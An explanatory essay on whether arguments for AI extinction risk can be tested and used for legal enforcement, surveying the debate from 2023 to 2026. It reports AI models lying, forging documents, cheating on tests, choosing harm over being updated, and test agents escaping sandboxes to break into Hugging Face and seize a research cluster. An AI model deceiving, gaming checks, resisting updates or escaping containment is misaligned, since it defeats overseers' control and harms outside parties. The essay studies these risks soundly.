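# Existential-risk arguments about AI: whether they can be tested, and whether they can support enforcement now

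## The extinction argument, the objection to it, and the terms used

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worry is decades old. In 1965, I. J. Good wrote about machines that would design better machines and far surpass human intelligence, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recounts. Since 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies have publicly expressed this fear, and legislators have begun to write bills to address it. Critics answer that nobody can test the claim today, so no regulator or court can use it to justify enforcement. They add that any rules it inspires would protect the companies already in the lead.

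Existential risk is distinct from catastrophic risk and present harm. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm short of extinction, such as an engineered epidemic that kills a million people. When legislators write the term into a statute, they define it by a number of deaths or a sum of money lost. *Present harm* is injury that has happened or is happening to identifiable people, such as a job applicant turned down by a faulty screening program.

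### The argument in two premises

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build their analysis on an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The philosophers use "extremely powerful" to mean having whatever capabilities a system would need to threaten humanity's survival, not a particular level of intelligence. They use "destroy" to cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices, which is why other writers say "destroy or disempower". The term doesn't cover a world in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal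 of freedom in private life.

The case for the first premise rests partly on recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement speeds up the next once AI systems can do AI research about as well as people. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems running much of the economy and the weapons could be dangerous enough. For the second premise, Cappelen and colleagues argue that people and powerful systems would compete for scarce resources, and that humanity's plans to control AI would bring the systems' goals into conflict with human ones.

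They also list four ways out. The science may prove too hard, or humanity may ban the research and keep the ban. If neither happens, the systems may have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals. Humanity needs only one of these to work. Writing F₁ to F₄ for the failure of each in turn, the probability of disaster is

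P(doom) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃)

If each of the four stages has a probability of one half, a figure invented for illustration, the product is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. In this form, the argument can support a serious risk even if neither premise is certain, and most of its defenders claim that extinction is a risk, not that it is certain.

Both the time frame and the burden of proof suit philosophy better than law. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, though they think the same challenges apply to shorter periods. They also want sceptics to bear the burden of explaining how humanity survives, whereas a court ordinarily puts the burden on whoever asks it to act.

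The second premise faces deeper doubts. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that superintelligence will presumably arrive some day, but he has never seen a careful account of how a motive plus superintelligence would lead to the death of every human. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, raises a similar doubt by treating risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. The exposure is every human life, but the direct hazard in the usual scenarios is an engineered virus or a nuclear war, and whether either could kill everyone is for other sciences to answer. If Benthall is right, an AI researcher testifying as an expert could speak with some authority about the first premise, but with very little about the final step of the second.

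### The objection in four steps

The critics' case, laid out in order, runs like this:

1. Nobody can test the extinction claim now, with today's systems or by a stated near date.
2. Enforcement needs present evidence.
3. So the extinction claim cannot ground enforcement.
4. What the claim does support is a system of prior permission, and prior permission favours incumbents.

*Enforcement* means applying an existing legal duty to a named party, with evidence and a remedy such as a fine or a court order. It does not include making new law, which a legislature may do on much looser evidence than a court needs. *Licensing*, the usual form of prior permission, means that nobody may train or release a model until an authority has agreed. An *incumbent* is an established leading AI company, such as OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for licensing in 2023. Critics who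 suspect that such requests are self-interested speak of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulation is shaped to serve the companies it regulates.

Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. Step one is wrong if any part of the argument has consequences that a laboratory can look for this year. Step two is too strong if "evidence" means evidence of injury. Driving over the alcohol limit is an offence even if the driver hits no one, and a law about AI could likewise penalise creating a danger or failing to disclose one.

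Step three is an inference, and it can fail even if the first two steps hold. Suppose the fear of extinction persuades a legislature to make AI companies publish safety plans. A regulator who later pursues a company for publishing nothing has to prove that it didn't publish a plan, and no one needs to mention extinction. Step four claims both that the argument leads to licensing and that licensing helps the leading companies. Refuting both claims would leave the regulator as short of evidence as before.

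### Unfalsifiable, or not testable yet

Critics often express step one by calling the extinction claim unfalsifiable. The term comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. Popper noticed that some claims can be refuted by a single example while others can't be refuted by any search. One floating lump of sodium refutes the claim that no metal floats on water, but no search can refute the claim that a metal that sings exists somewhere in the universe, because it might be in a place no one has searched yet.

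Like the singing-metal statement, the claim that AI will one day destroy humanity cannot be falsified, because every year that people survive is compatible with it. Adding a date makes it falsifiable, but only once that date has passed. If the claim is instead that extinction by 2036 has a 10 percent probability, humanity's survival to that date would not contradict it. None of this makes the original claim false or meaningless. Popper used falsifiability to distinguish empirical science from other kinds of inquiry, and he thought much outside empirical science was worth discussing.

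A horoscope that promises change "when you are ready for it" is unfalsifiable in principle, because if nothing changes, the astrologer can say the reader was not ready. A roofer's assurance that a new roof will last forty years is only not testable yet. It can't be confirmed until the forty years have passed, but a leak in the second winter would count against it. House buyers and insurers routinely act on claims like this.

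The extinction argument can be testable or untestable, depending on how its defenders use it. It is testable when a defender names *precursors* in advance, meaning behaviour or capabilities observable today that must come before the catastrophe if the argument is right, and agrees to reconsider if they fail to appear. It becomes untestable when a defender counts a misbehaving model as confirmation and a well-behaved one as deceptive. Extinction itself would finally confirm the argument but leave no court to hear the evidence, so the law can only ever use precursors.

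### From the 2023 letters to September 2026

The present dispute dates from March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The letter called for safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase borrowed from criminal law, where the prosecution has to meet that standard. It also called for dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for the harm AI causes. These demands go well beyond licensing, and that already weakens step four somewhat.

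On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. The Center added that the harms people already feel needed addressing too. The statement was a remarkable political signal, but it imposes no legal duty that anyone could breach.

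The best-known reply had appeared two months earlier, on 31 March. The pause letter's first reference was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter's use of their paper. They objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from exploited workers, taken data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote. They wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures.

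This was also a request for new law, but unlike with the pause, an inspector could check compliance immediately. The pause could not be enforced without a clear threshold, and Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

For a while, policymakers gave more weight to AI's present harms than to existential risk. By the Paris summit in early 2025, governments had moved away from existential risk, and Brookings welcomed the shift, treating the danger as real but less urgent than harms already under way. Brookings ranked them this way because it believed that progress was slowing and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, but later developments have weakened the case for that belief.

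The dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction became prominent again in September 2026. Barrett (2026) recalls in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked into another company's systems that summer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, agreed and put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which led Benthall to ask what outcome could be similarly bad. People had resigned from AI companies with such warnings before. The new element, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, was that important staff still at the company publicly endorsed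 the warning.

The journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, judged these warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but also thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. They also reported that critics suspected the companies of inviting regulation that would suit them as the dominant incumbents. The first and last steps of the objection were therefore public within a day of the warning. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, noted that Washington had no mandatory national framework for AI companies. At the end of the month, the White House and the leading companies signed voluntary standards.

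### Who presses the objection, and why

AI ethics researchers start from the people AI has already hurt. Timnit Gebru, first author of the 2023 reply, says in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that executives advertise their products as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws". Gebru calls this regulatory capture, but it is nearly the opposite of the capture in step four. Licensing would put a public authority between a company and its product, whereas Gebru complains that the companies want no authority there.

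The sceptical scientists care more about whether the claim is true, and they do not all doubt the same part of it. Some reject the first premise, at least for current methods. In a survey of 475 AI researchers cited by Brookings, 76 percent thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence, though the survey was published in March 2025 and is already dated. Marcus attacks the second premise. He also holds that a decade of doom talk has made the leading companies richer, because investors take every warning as a promise of power. That is possible, but the same investors also saw revenue rising, and it would be hard to tell which motivated them. Writers also disagree about how much weight to give insiders' opinions. The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks that working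 in the industry makes people less reliable about its future, while VandeHei and Allen treat insiders' access as a reason to listen to them.

Free-market writers distrust the proposed remedy, regulation, most of all. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked what hypothesis the pessimists were testing and what would falsify it. He compared executives who call for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. Andreessen has a financial interest in the answer too, because he invests in AI start-ups. The conservative American commentator Mollie Hemingway also fears censorship. *Mollie Hemingway* (LaChance, 2026) quotes her warning that the aim is to "keep anybody else out for decades to come".

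Lind, who is not a libertarian, takes a similar position in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). Lind argues that existing laws, with modifications, are enough because AI is a tool with different uses in different sectors. Lind cites Lina Khan, the former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Khan offers less support than Lind suggests, since she went on to say that new efforts should proceed alongside enforcement of the old laws.

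These critics can agree that warnings of extinction benefit established companies and still want incompatible policies. Gebru and colleagues would place more legal duties on AI companies, while Andreessen would place fewer. A licensing scheme that exempted small firms might address Andreessen's worry about competition, but it would not help workers or artists who have already been harmed.

### The questions to answer, in order

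Public argument tends to begin with who gains, and there it usually stays. But a rule that enriches OpenAI may still answer a real danger, and a rule that hurts OpenAI may be useless. Someone who has an extinction argument in hand and wants to know what legal use it can bear does better to leave motive until last:

1. Which parts of the argument can anyone test now?
2. What have tests and incidents already shown?
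3. How much are the probability estimates worth?
4. What does the relevant law require someone to prove?
5. Which legal instrument fits the evidence that is left?
6. Who gains from that instrument, and who pays for it?

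## Splitting the argument into parts that can be tested

An argument that AI could cause human extinction cannot be tested as a whole, but most of its premises concern things that would happen well before extinction. To find the testable premises, an analyst can state each one so that it could be false even if the others were true. For each premise, the analyst then lists an observation that would count against it, a date by which someone could make that observation, and what would remain unknown after the test. The analyst has to write down the observation before the result comes in, because a determined defender can fit almost any result to a theory afterwards.

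*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument in enough detail to split it into testable parts. It describes two routes to extinction. The first is through accidents and misuse, such as people making biological or chemical weapons with AI's help. This route rests on different premises from the second and would need its own list of steps. The second, which the paper calls the more prominent concern, involves AI systems whose goals conflict with human survival. That argument starts from the difficulty of specifying exactly what one wants, as when King Midas wished for a golden touch and his food turned to gold. It adds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. The table lists the second argument's five steps, with illustrative tests and dates.

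| Premise | Observation that would count against it | Date | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI system to do | Outside testers find no serious departures from a developer's published rules, in situations the testers devised | End of 2027 | Whether the rules hold in situations nobody imagined |
| Systems with almost any goal will try to stay in operation and gain resources | Agents on long tasks shut down on request and leave spare access unused | End of 2027 | Whether they would do so if resistance could succeed |
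| Self-improvement will carry AI far beyond human ability | Progress slows even as AI does a growing share of AI research | End of 2028 | How far later improvement could go |
| Systems will resist correction | Retraining removes an unwanted goal, and the goal does not return | End of 2027 | Whether a more capable system could hide the goal |
| A superintelligent system would defeat every attempt to regain control | None that anyone could safely arrange | None | All of it |

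Testing can weaken this argument more easily than it can establish it. The probability that all five premises are true cannot be higher than the probability of the least likely one, so clear evidence against any premise weakens the conclusion. Evidence for four of the premises would still leave the fifth untested.

### The charge that the theory makes no predictions

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) states the objection most fully. It is a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's thesis is that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very unlike human ones, and that once they are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are the founders of Mechanize, an AI company, and have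 a stake in the answer because their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

They ask for a theory with some evidence behind it, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof, which they say would be unreasonable. They call a theory of how AI learns "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems, and no testable ones about earlier systems. An observation could contradict such a theory in principle, but nobody could make that observation in time for it to be useful.

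They also object to how Yudkowsky and Soares have handled evidence. They say the two did not anticipate language models or predict that systems this good at language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. When the models arrived, Yudkowsky and Soares said that their theory had been compatible with them all along. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos made a similar distinction between research programmes that predict new facts and programmes that are revised only to fit facts already known.

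Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason for discounting good behaviour in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the book's website. Companies train chatbots over and over to sound friendly, so a chatbot's claim to be friendly gives little evidence about what drives it. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anybody. Someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

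The cookie comparison is only partly fair, because nobody trained the colleague by rewarding thousands of friendly gestures and penalising the rest. If a kind system and a strange one would both be polite in 99 conversations out of 100, a polite conversation is not evidence for either one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the evidence has to come from unusual and high-pressure situations instead. That is reasonable, but it means that good behaviour in those situations has to count as evidence against their argument.

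### Six cases and two readings

The same page lists six cases in which, Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the strangeness shows:

1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. The testers had used prompts that invited such reasoning. Anthropic believed the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market.
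2. In a fictional scenario built by Anthropic, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks, for instance by returning the answers that a test expected instead of solving the problem. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
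4. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made violently antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Several chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases to the point of psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares read the list as support for "alien drives", strange motives that overlap with helpfulness in ordinary use but diverge from it in other situations. Barnett and colleagues think it supports "human drives" instead. They point out that Hitler was human and that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and they say such behaviour is rare in chatbots, as it is in people. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and argue that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent machines that are morally similar to them.

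S.K., a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, replied line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. notes that nobody set out to turn Grok into a Nazi. The post reproduces what S.K. calls alleged instructions from xAI, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Almost no ordinary person given that instruction would start role-playing as Hitler. S.K. also gives a better example of a drive without an obvious human counterpart, an obsession with spirals in one version of ChatGPT. S.K. adds that if the drives really are human, controlling them might be no easier than stopping Germans from embracing Nazism would have been.

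Commenters made a similar point on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay. One called the alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with ordinary selfish aims would also be dangerous. Another replied that this might be a good argument but was no longer the one in the book. Both are right, because whether the drives are alien matters a great deal to Yudkowsky and Soares but much less to someone who argues only that the goals of powerful systems might conflict with human ones.

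The six cases can't settle which reading is correct. Models learn from human writing, so both theories predict some misconduct that looks human. Other examples on the page fit the alien reading better. Models have drifted into gibberish when left to talk to each other, praised prose that people find dreadful, and walled a Minecraft player into a small box to "protect" the player. Barnett and colleagues don't discuss these examples. They do discuss jailbreaks, the strange inputs that make a model drop its rules, but dismiss them, arguing that future systems need not face hostile inputs. Even the examples that fit the alien reading better support only the claim that these systems are strange, not that they have a motive to kill anyone.

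The two sides also dispute who deserves credit for predicting such failures. A commenter on the forum traces them to a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles, collecting the reward on each lap. The example somewhat weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim to credit. It also shows that researchers can test this part of the argument on very weak systems, and were already doing so in the 1990s.

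### One premise worked through

One premise is that AI trained by current methods acquires goals its makers did not intend. On the book's website, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* illustrates the mechanism with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to want approving looks, bright colours, or a mixture of many such things. Each would produce a red barn during training, so training alone can't determine which one the AI ends up with, and the difference would appear only in a new situation.

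Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy. Evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, and humans then invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the standard method of training AI, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think gradient descent is more like a brain learning than a species evolving, and that people do mostly absorb what their upbringing teaches. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too. A commenter on the forum replied that being able to adjust every number doesn't give developers fine control. In practice, they choose a fairly crude measure of success and let an automatic procedure do the rest. Neither analogy can settle the matter, so it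 makes sense to turn to experiments.

Three terms in the premise need definitions before it can be tested. A *goal* should mean a result that the system keeps steering towards when the setting and the available means change, so a single bad answer would not count. *Did not intend* needs a written standard, such as the rules of conduct that OpenAI publishes for its models. *Acquires* should exclude behaviour that a company's own instructions caused, which may rule out the Grok case. With these definitions, the premise is a stronger claim than that chatbots make mistakes, and it could turn out to be false.

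In one possible test, outside researchers would choose twenty kinds of behaviour that a developer's rules forbid. They would test for each in many settings, without prompts that invite it, on every leading model released before the end of 2027. The premise would lose support if none of the behaviours recurred across settings, or if retraining permanently removed every one that did.

Suppose someone thinks the premise as likely to be true as false. This person expects the researchers to find an unintended goal with probability 0.9 if the premise is true. The figure is 0.3 if it is false, since researchers sometimes mistake confusion for a goal. All of these numbers are invented. If the researchers find such a goal, the estimate should rise from 50 percent to

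0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75 percent

If they find none, it should fall to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5 percent

A defender who would accept the rise but refuse the fall isn't treating the experiment as a test. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this at times. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, also on their website, discusses a finding that seems to favour their opponents, since it suggests that training a model to behave well in one way could make it behave well in others. They answer that a model switches between personas, and that the machinery choosing the persona is what matters. That may be true, but they could have given the same answer to almost any experiment of this kind. It would be more convincing if they also named a result that would count as evidence about the machinery.

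Even a clear result would leave much unsettled. An unintended goal might be harmless, as an excessive tendency to flatter users mostly is. A system might also hide a goal from the researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from current language models may not carry over to superintelligence, because a new method might replace these models or the systems might redesign themselves. This warning applies equally to good news about current models, which would count against their theory, and to the six cases offered as evidence for it.

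### The step nobody can rehearse

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the hardest part of the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system only while it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, but its good behaviour has to carry over to the first time it could cause one. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that engineers will get only one try.

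Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between before and after. Microsoft is their example of something in between, because nobody can switch it off but it can't wipe out humanity. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which people can notice problems and fix them. They point to the path from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI made its models far more controllable by releasing them, watching what went wrong and patching it.

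S.K. replies with a scenario from *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast in story form, in which a company improves its models step by step and fails to notice that one of them has turned against it. A story is not evidence, as Barnett and colleagues would point out. S.K.'s stronger point is that the best models can probably tell when someone is testing them, so some patches may have seemed successful only because the model recognised the test. Researchers can already study how often this happens.

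The dispute over a middle range is therefore partly testable too. Barnett and colleagues should expect serious failures to appear while systems are still weak, and to be fixable. Their opponents should expect some fixes to hide a problem instead of removing it. No experiment can show in advance how a system would behave when it really could take control, because giving it a real chance to do so would create the danger the experiment was meant to study.

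Carlsmith also shows that someone can accept the alien reading without having to conclude that doom is certain. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which Carlsmith wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, he allows that systems with alien motives might still be reliable enough to use. But he says that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange drives to turn down opportunities for power "seems extremely dangerous". This claim about risk needs much less support than the book's claim that survival is wildly improbable.

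### What academic papers offer for testing

Peer-reviewed articles might make sharper predictions than popular books and blogs. To find the assumptions behind the academic case, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. The search returned 233 records. After removing 45 duplicates, they read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 articles, which they narrowed to 81 on closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these and used a shared coding sheet to record how each paper defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and which social and material conditions it considered.

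The reviewers criticise many papers for measuring AI against humans in games and benchmarks and then generalising from the scores. A considerable share link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, which outsiders cannot readily observe. Calculations of probabilities and thresholds are very common, and the reviewers think they make the reasoning look more precise than it is. Some papers predict a sudden loss of control, but the literature is unclear about which warning signs to watch for. Almost none of the papers reviewed discuss the chips, money, institutions and politics on which AI development depends.

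The complaint about warning signs is serious and bears most directly on whether the argument can be tested. The complaint about consciousness is less damaging than it seems. None of the five steps that Swoboda and colleagues set out requires a conscious machine, so a defender can drop the word without weakening the argument.

The review by Bareis and colleagues does not prove that the argument is untestable. They state in their methods, before any analysis, that these futures can be neither proven nor disproven, so this is a starting assumption and not a result of their coding. They also describe their findings with words such as "many" and "a small number", so a reader can't tell how many of the 81 papers make a dated prediction. The databases they chose leave out much of the debate, and they acknowledge that critical authors in particular seem to publish elsewhere.

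Some of their own papers suggest otherwise. The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the idea of runaway self-improvement by pointing to slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity. Whether or not he is right, people can measure both trends, which bear on the third row of the table. Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, a claim that at least has a date. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the feared futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths that policymakers must treat as a priority. But a review of how people argue for a risk can show only that the arguments are poor, not that the risk is low.

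In *The Myth of AGI*, Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, finds three connected fallacies in scenarios of doom from artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence across the board. In Georgia Tech's account of the work, Mueller objects that nobody agrees on what AGI is and that AI always works towards a goal people have set. For example, a program in a boat-racing game circled the course to collect points instead of finishing the race, which Mueller considers a scoring fault of a kind programmers can fix. Mueller also argues that an AI would need robots, a power supply and the means to maintain itself to escape human control, and that the laws of physics limit how powerful any machine can become. Mueller therefore prefers rules for each sector, such as copyright law for data scraping and drug regulators for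 medical AI.

The boat is another case like the simulated cyclist of 1998, and Mueller's explanation of it is sound. But it doesn't refute the premise, because a badly chosen reward is one way a system could acquire a goal its makers did not intend. The claim that programmers can fix such faults is more useful because it can be tested. If it is true, an unwanted behaviour should go away once developers try to remove it. Jailbreaks are a difficult case for this claim, because companies have worked hard to stop them and, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, skilled users still found new ones within hours of a model's release.

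### How far a test would move people

Even a good test may change few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, examined this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-range predictions, and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists. They were not a random sample of experts, because they had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by members of the wider effective altruism community.

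Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate had fallen from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because AI risk had started getting attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

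The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with a near answer that would change someone's estimate of the distant risk. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates a good one with numbers. A concerned participant starts at 25 percent and sees a 20 percent chance of a reassuring answer by 2030. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2 percent, and the other answer would raise it to 29.7 percent. The figures have to balance:

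0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

The balance can be used to check anyone who offers a crux. A person who expects the likely answer to raise their estimate slightly must be willing to let the unlikely answer lower it a lot. In the matching example for a sceptic who starts at 1 percent, a question has a 20 percent chance of an alarming answer, which would raise the estimate to 3.37 percent. Otherwise the estimate would fall to 0.41 percent.

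These are large shifts for one question, but they leave most of the uncertainty in place. A common way to score a forecast is by its expected squared error, which for a probability p is p(1 − p). The concerned participant's expected error starts at 0.1875 and falls on average to about 0.179 once the answer to the crux is known, a reduction of about 5 percent. Knowing humanity's fate would reduce it to zero. At least half the participants in each group had a question at least this good.

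Finding one question that would bring the two sides closer together was harder. The best one was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities by 2030, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5 percent. Questions on popular topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, would narrow it less. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI system actually seeking power.

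The effect can be larger than the 5 percent average in the less likely case. The sceptics said that demonstrations would sway them where theory had not, so an alarming result could shift their views much further than the average. Several cruxes together might also shift views more than one alone, although nobody in the project measured how much the answers would overlap. Results on current models, which the next section covers, are therefore useful even if no single one settles the question.

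The groups differed most in how they expected the world to work. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future only in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group thought of the large animals that died out when humans arrived. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some severe outcome from AI at 30 percent and the concerned at 40 percent. A test with results in 2030 can't do much to settle a disagreement about how fast the world changes.

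### Whether poor testability counts against the claim

Defenders often reply that the claim is about what will happen *if* someone builds a superintelligence by current methods, so the absence of disaster today proves nothing. A commenter on the forum adds that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that sound reasoning about the future doesn't need present examples. This answers people who ask why AI hasn't killed anyone yet better than it answers Barnett and colleagues, who never asked for a catastrophe. An engineer can say that a bridge will collapse under a hundred tonnes without loading it, because other people have tested the same steel. The extinction argument needs comparable test evidence, and the first four rows of the table are the place to look for it.

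Poor testability doesn't make a claim false, but it does affect how confident a person is entitled to be. Someone who says that AI might cause extinction can argue partly from the fact that nobody knows how to rule it out, but someone who says that extinction is nearly certain is claiming to understand how these systems develop, and that understanding should produce some predictions along the way. Barnett and colleagues' criticism therefore applies much more strongly to Yudkowsky and Soares than to the average participant in the concerned group, who put the risk at 20 percent.

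Confident denial of existential risk from AI is also hard to test. Extinction caused by AI would refute it, but nobody would be left to record the result. Earlier evidence may not settle the disagreement either. Two doctors may agree that a patient's fever will rise for two days but disagree about whether the patient will live. Since both expect the fever, a temperature reading on the first day can't show which of them is right, and the optimist has no more grounds than the pessimist to call the other unscientific.

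The same procedure therefore applies to the reassuring theories. Barnett and colleagues predict that developers will keep finding and fixing problems as systems grow stronger, and Mueller predicts that programmers can correct a misaligned machine. Each could name a failure that should be gone by the end of 2027 and agree to reconsider the prediction if the failure remains.

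## What tests and incidents show about current AI systems

The extinction argument predicts four precursors: unauthorised action, deception, resistance to correction and dangerous capability. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside investigators recorded examples of all four, although the evidence of resistance to correction comes mostly from simulations. Nearly all the examples come from tests, many run with safeguards turned off, and much of the evidence is public only because developers chose to publish it.

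### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit one specified software flaw and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

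About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

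OpenAI took eight days to notice, and the eventual alert was about an intrusion into its own systems. The technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary shows that its staff had seen earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used a message board and reached the internet during training | One team observed both |
| 27 June | Used a message board during an ExploitGym test | Responders traced an alert to the board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
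| 4–7 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new board and got back onto the internet | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, which then shut them out | Did not notice |
| 19 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert and began stopping the tests |
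| 20–21 July | | Connected its agents to the break-in and disclosed it |

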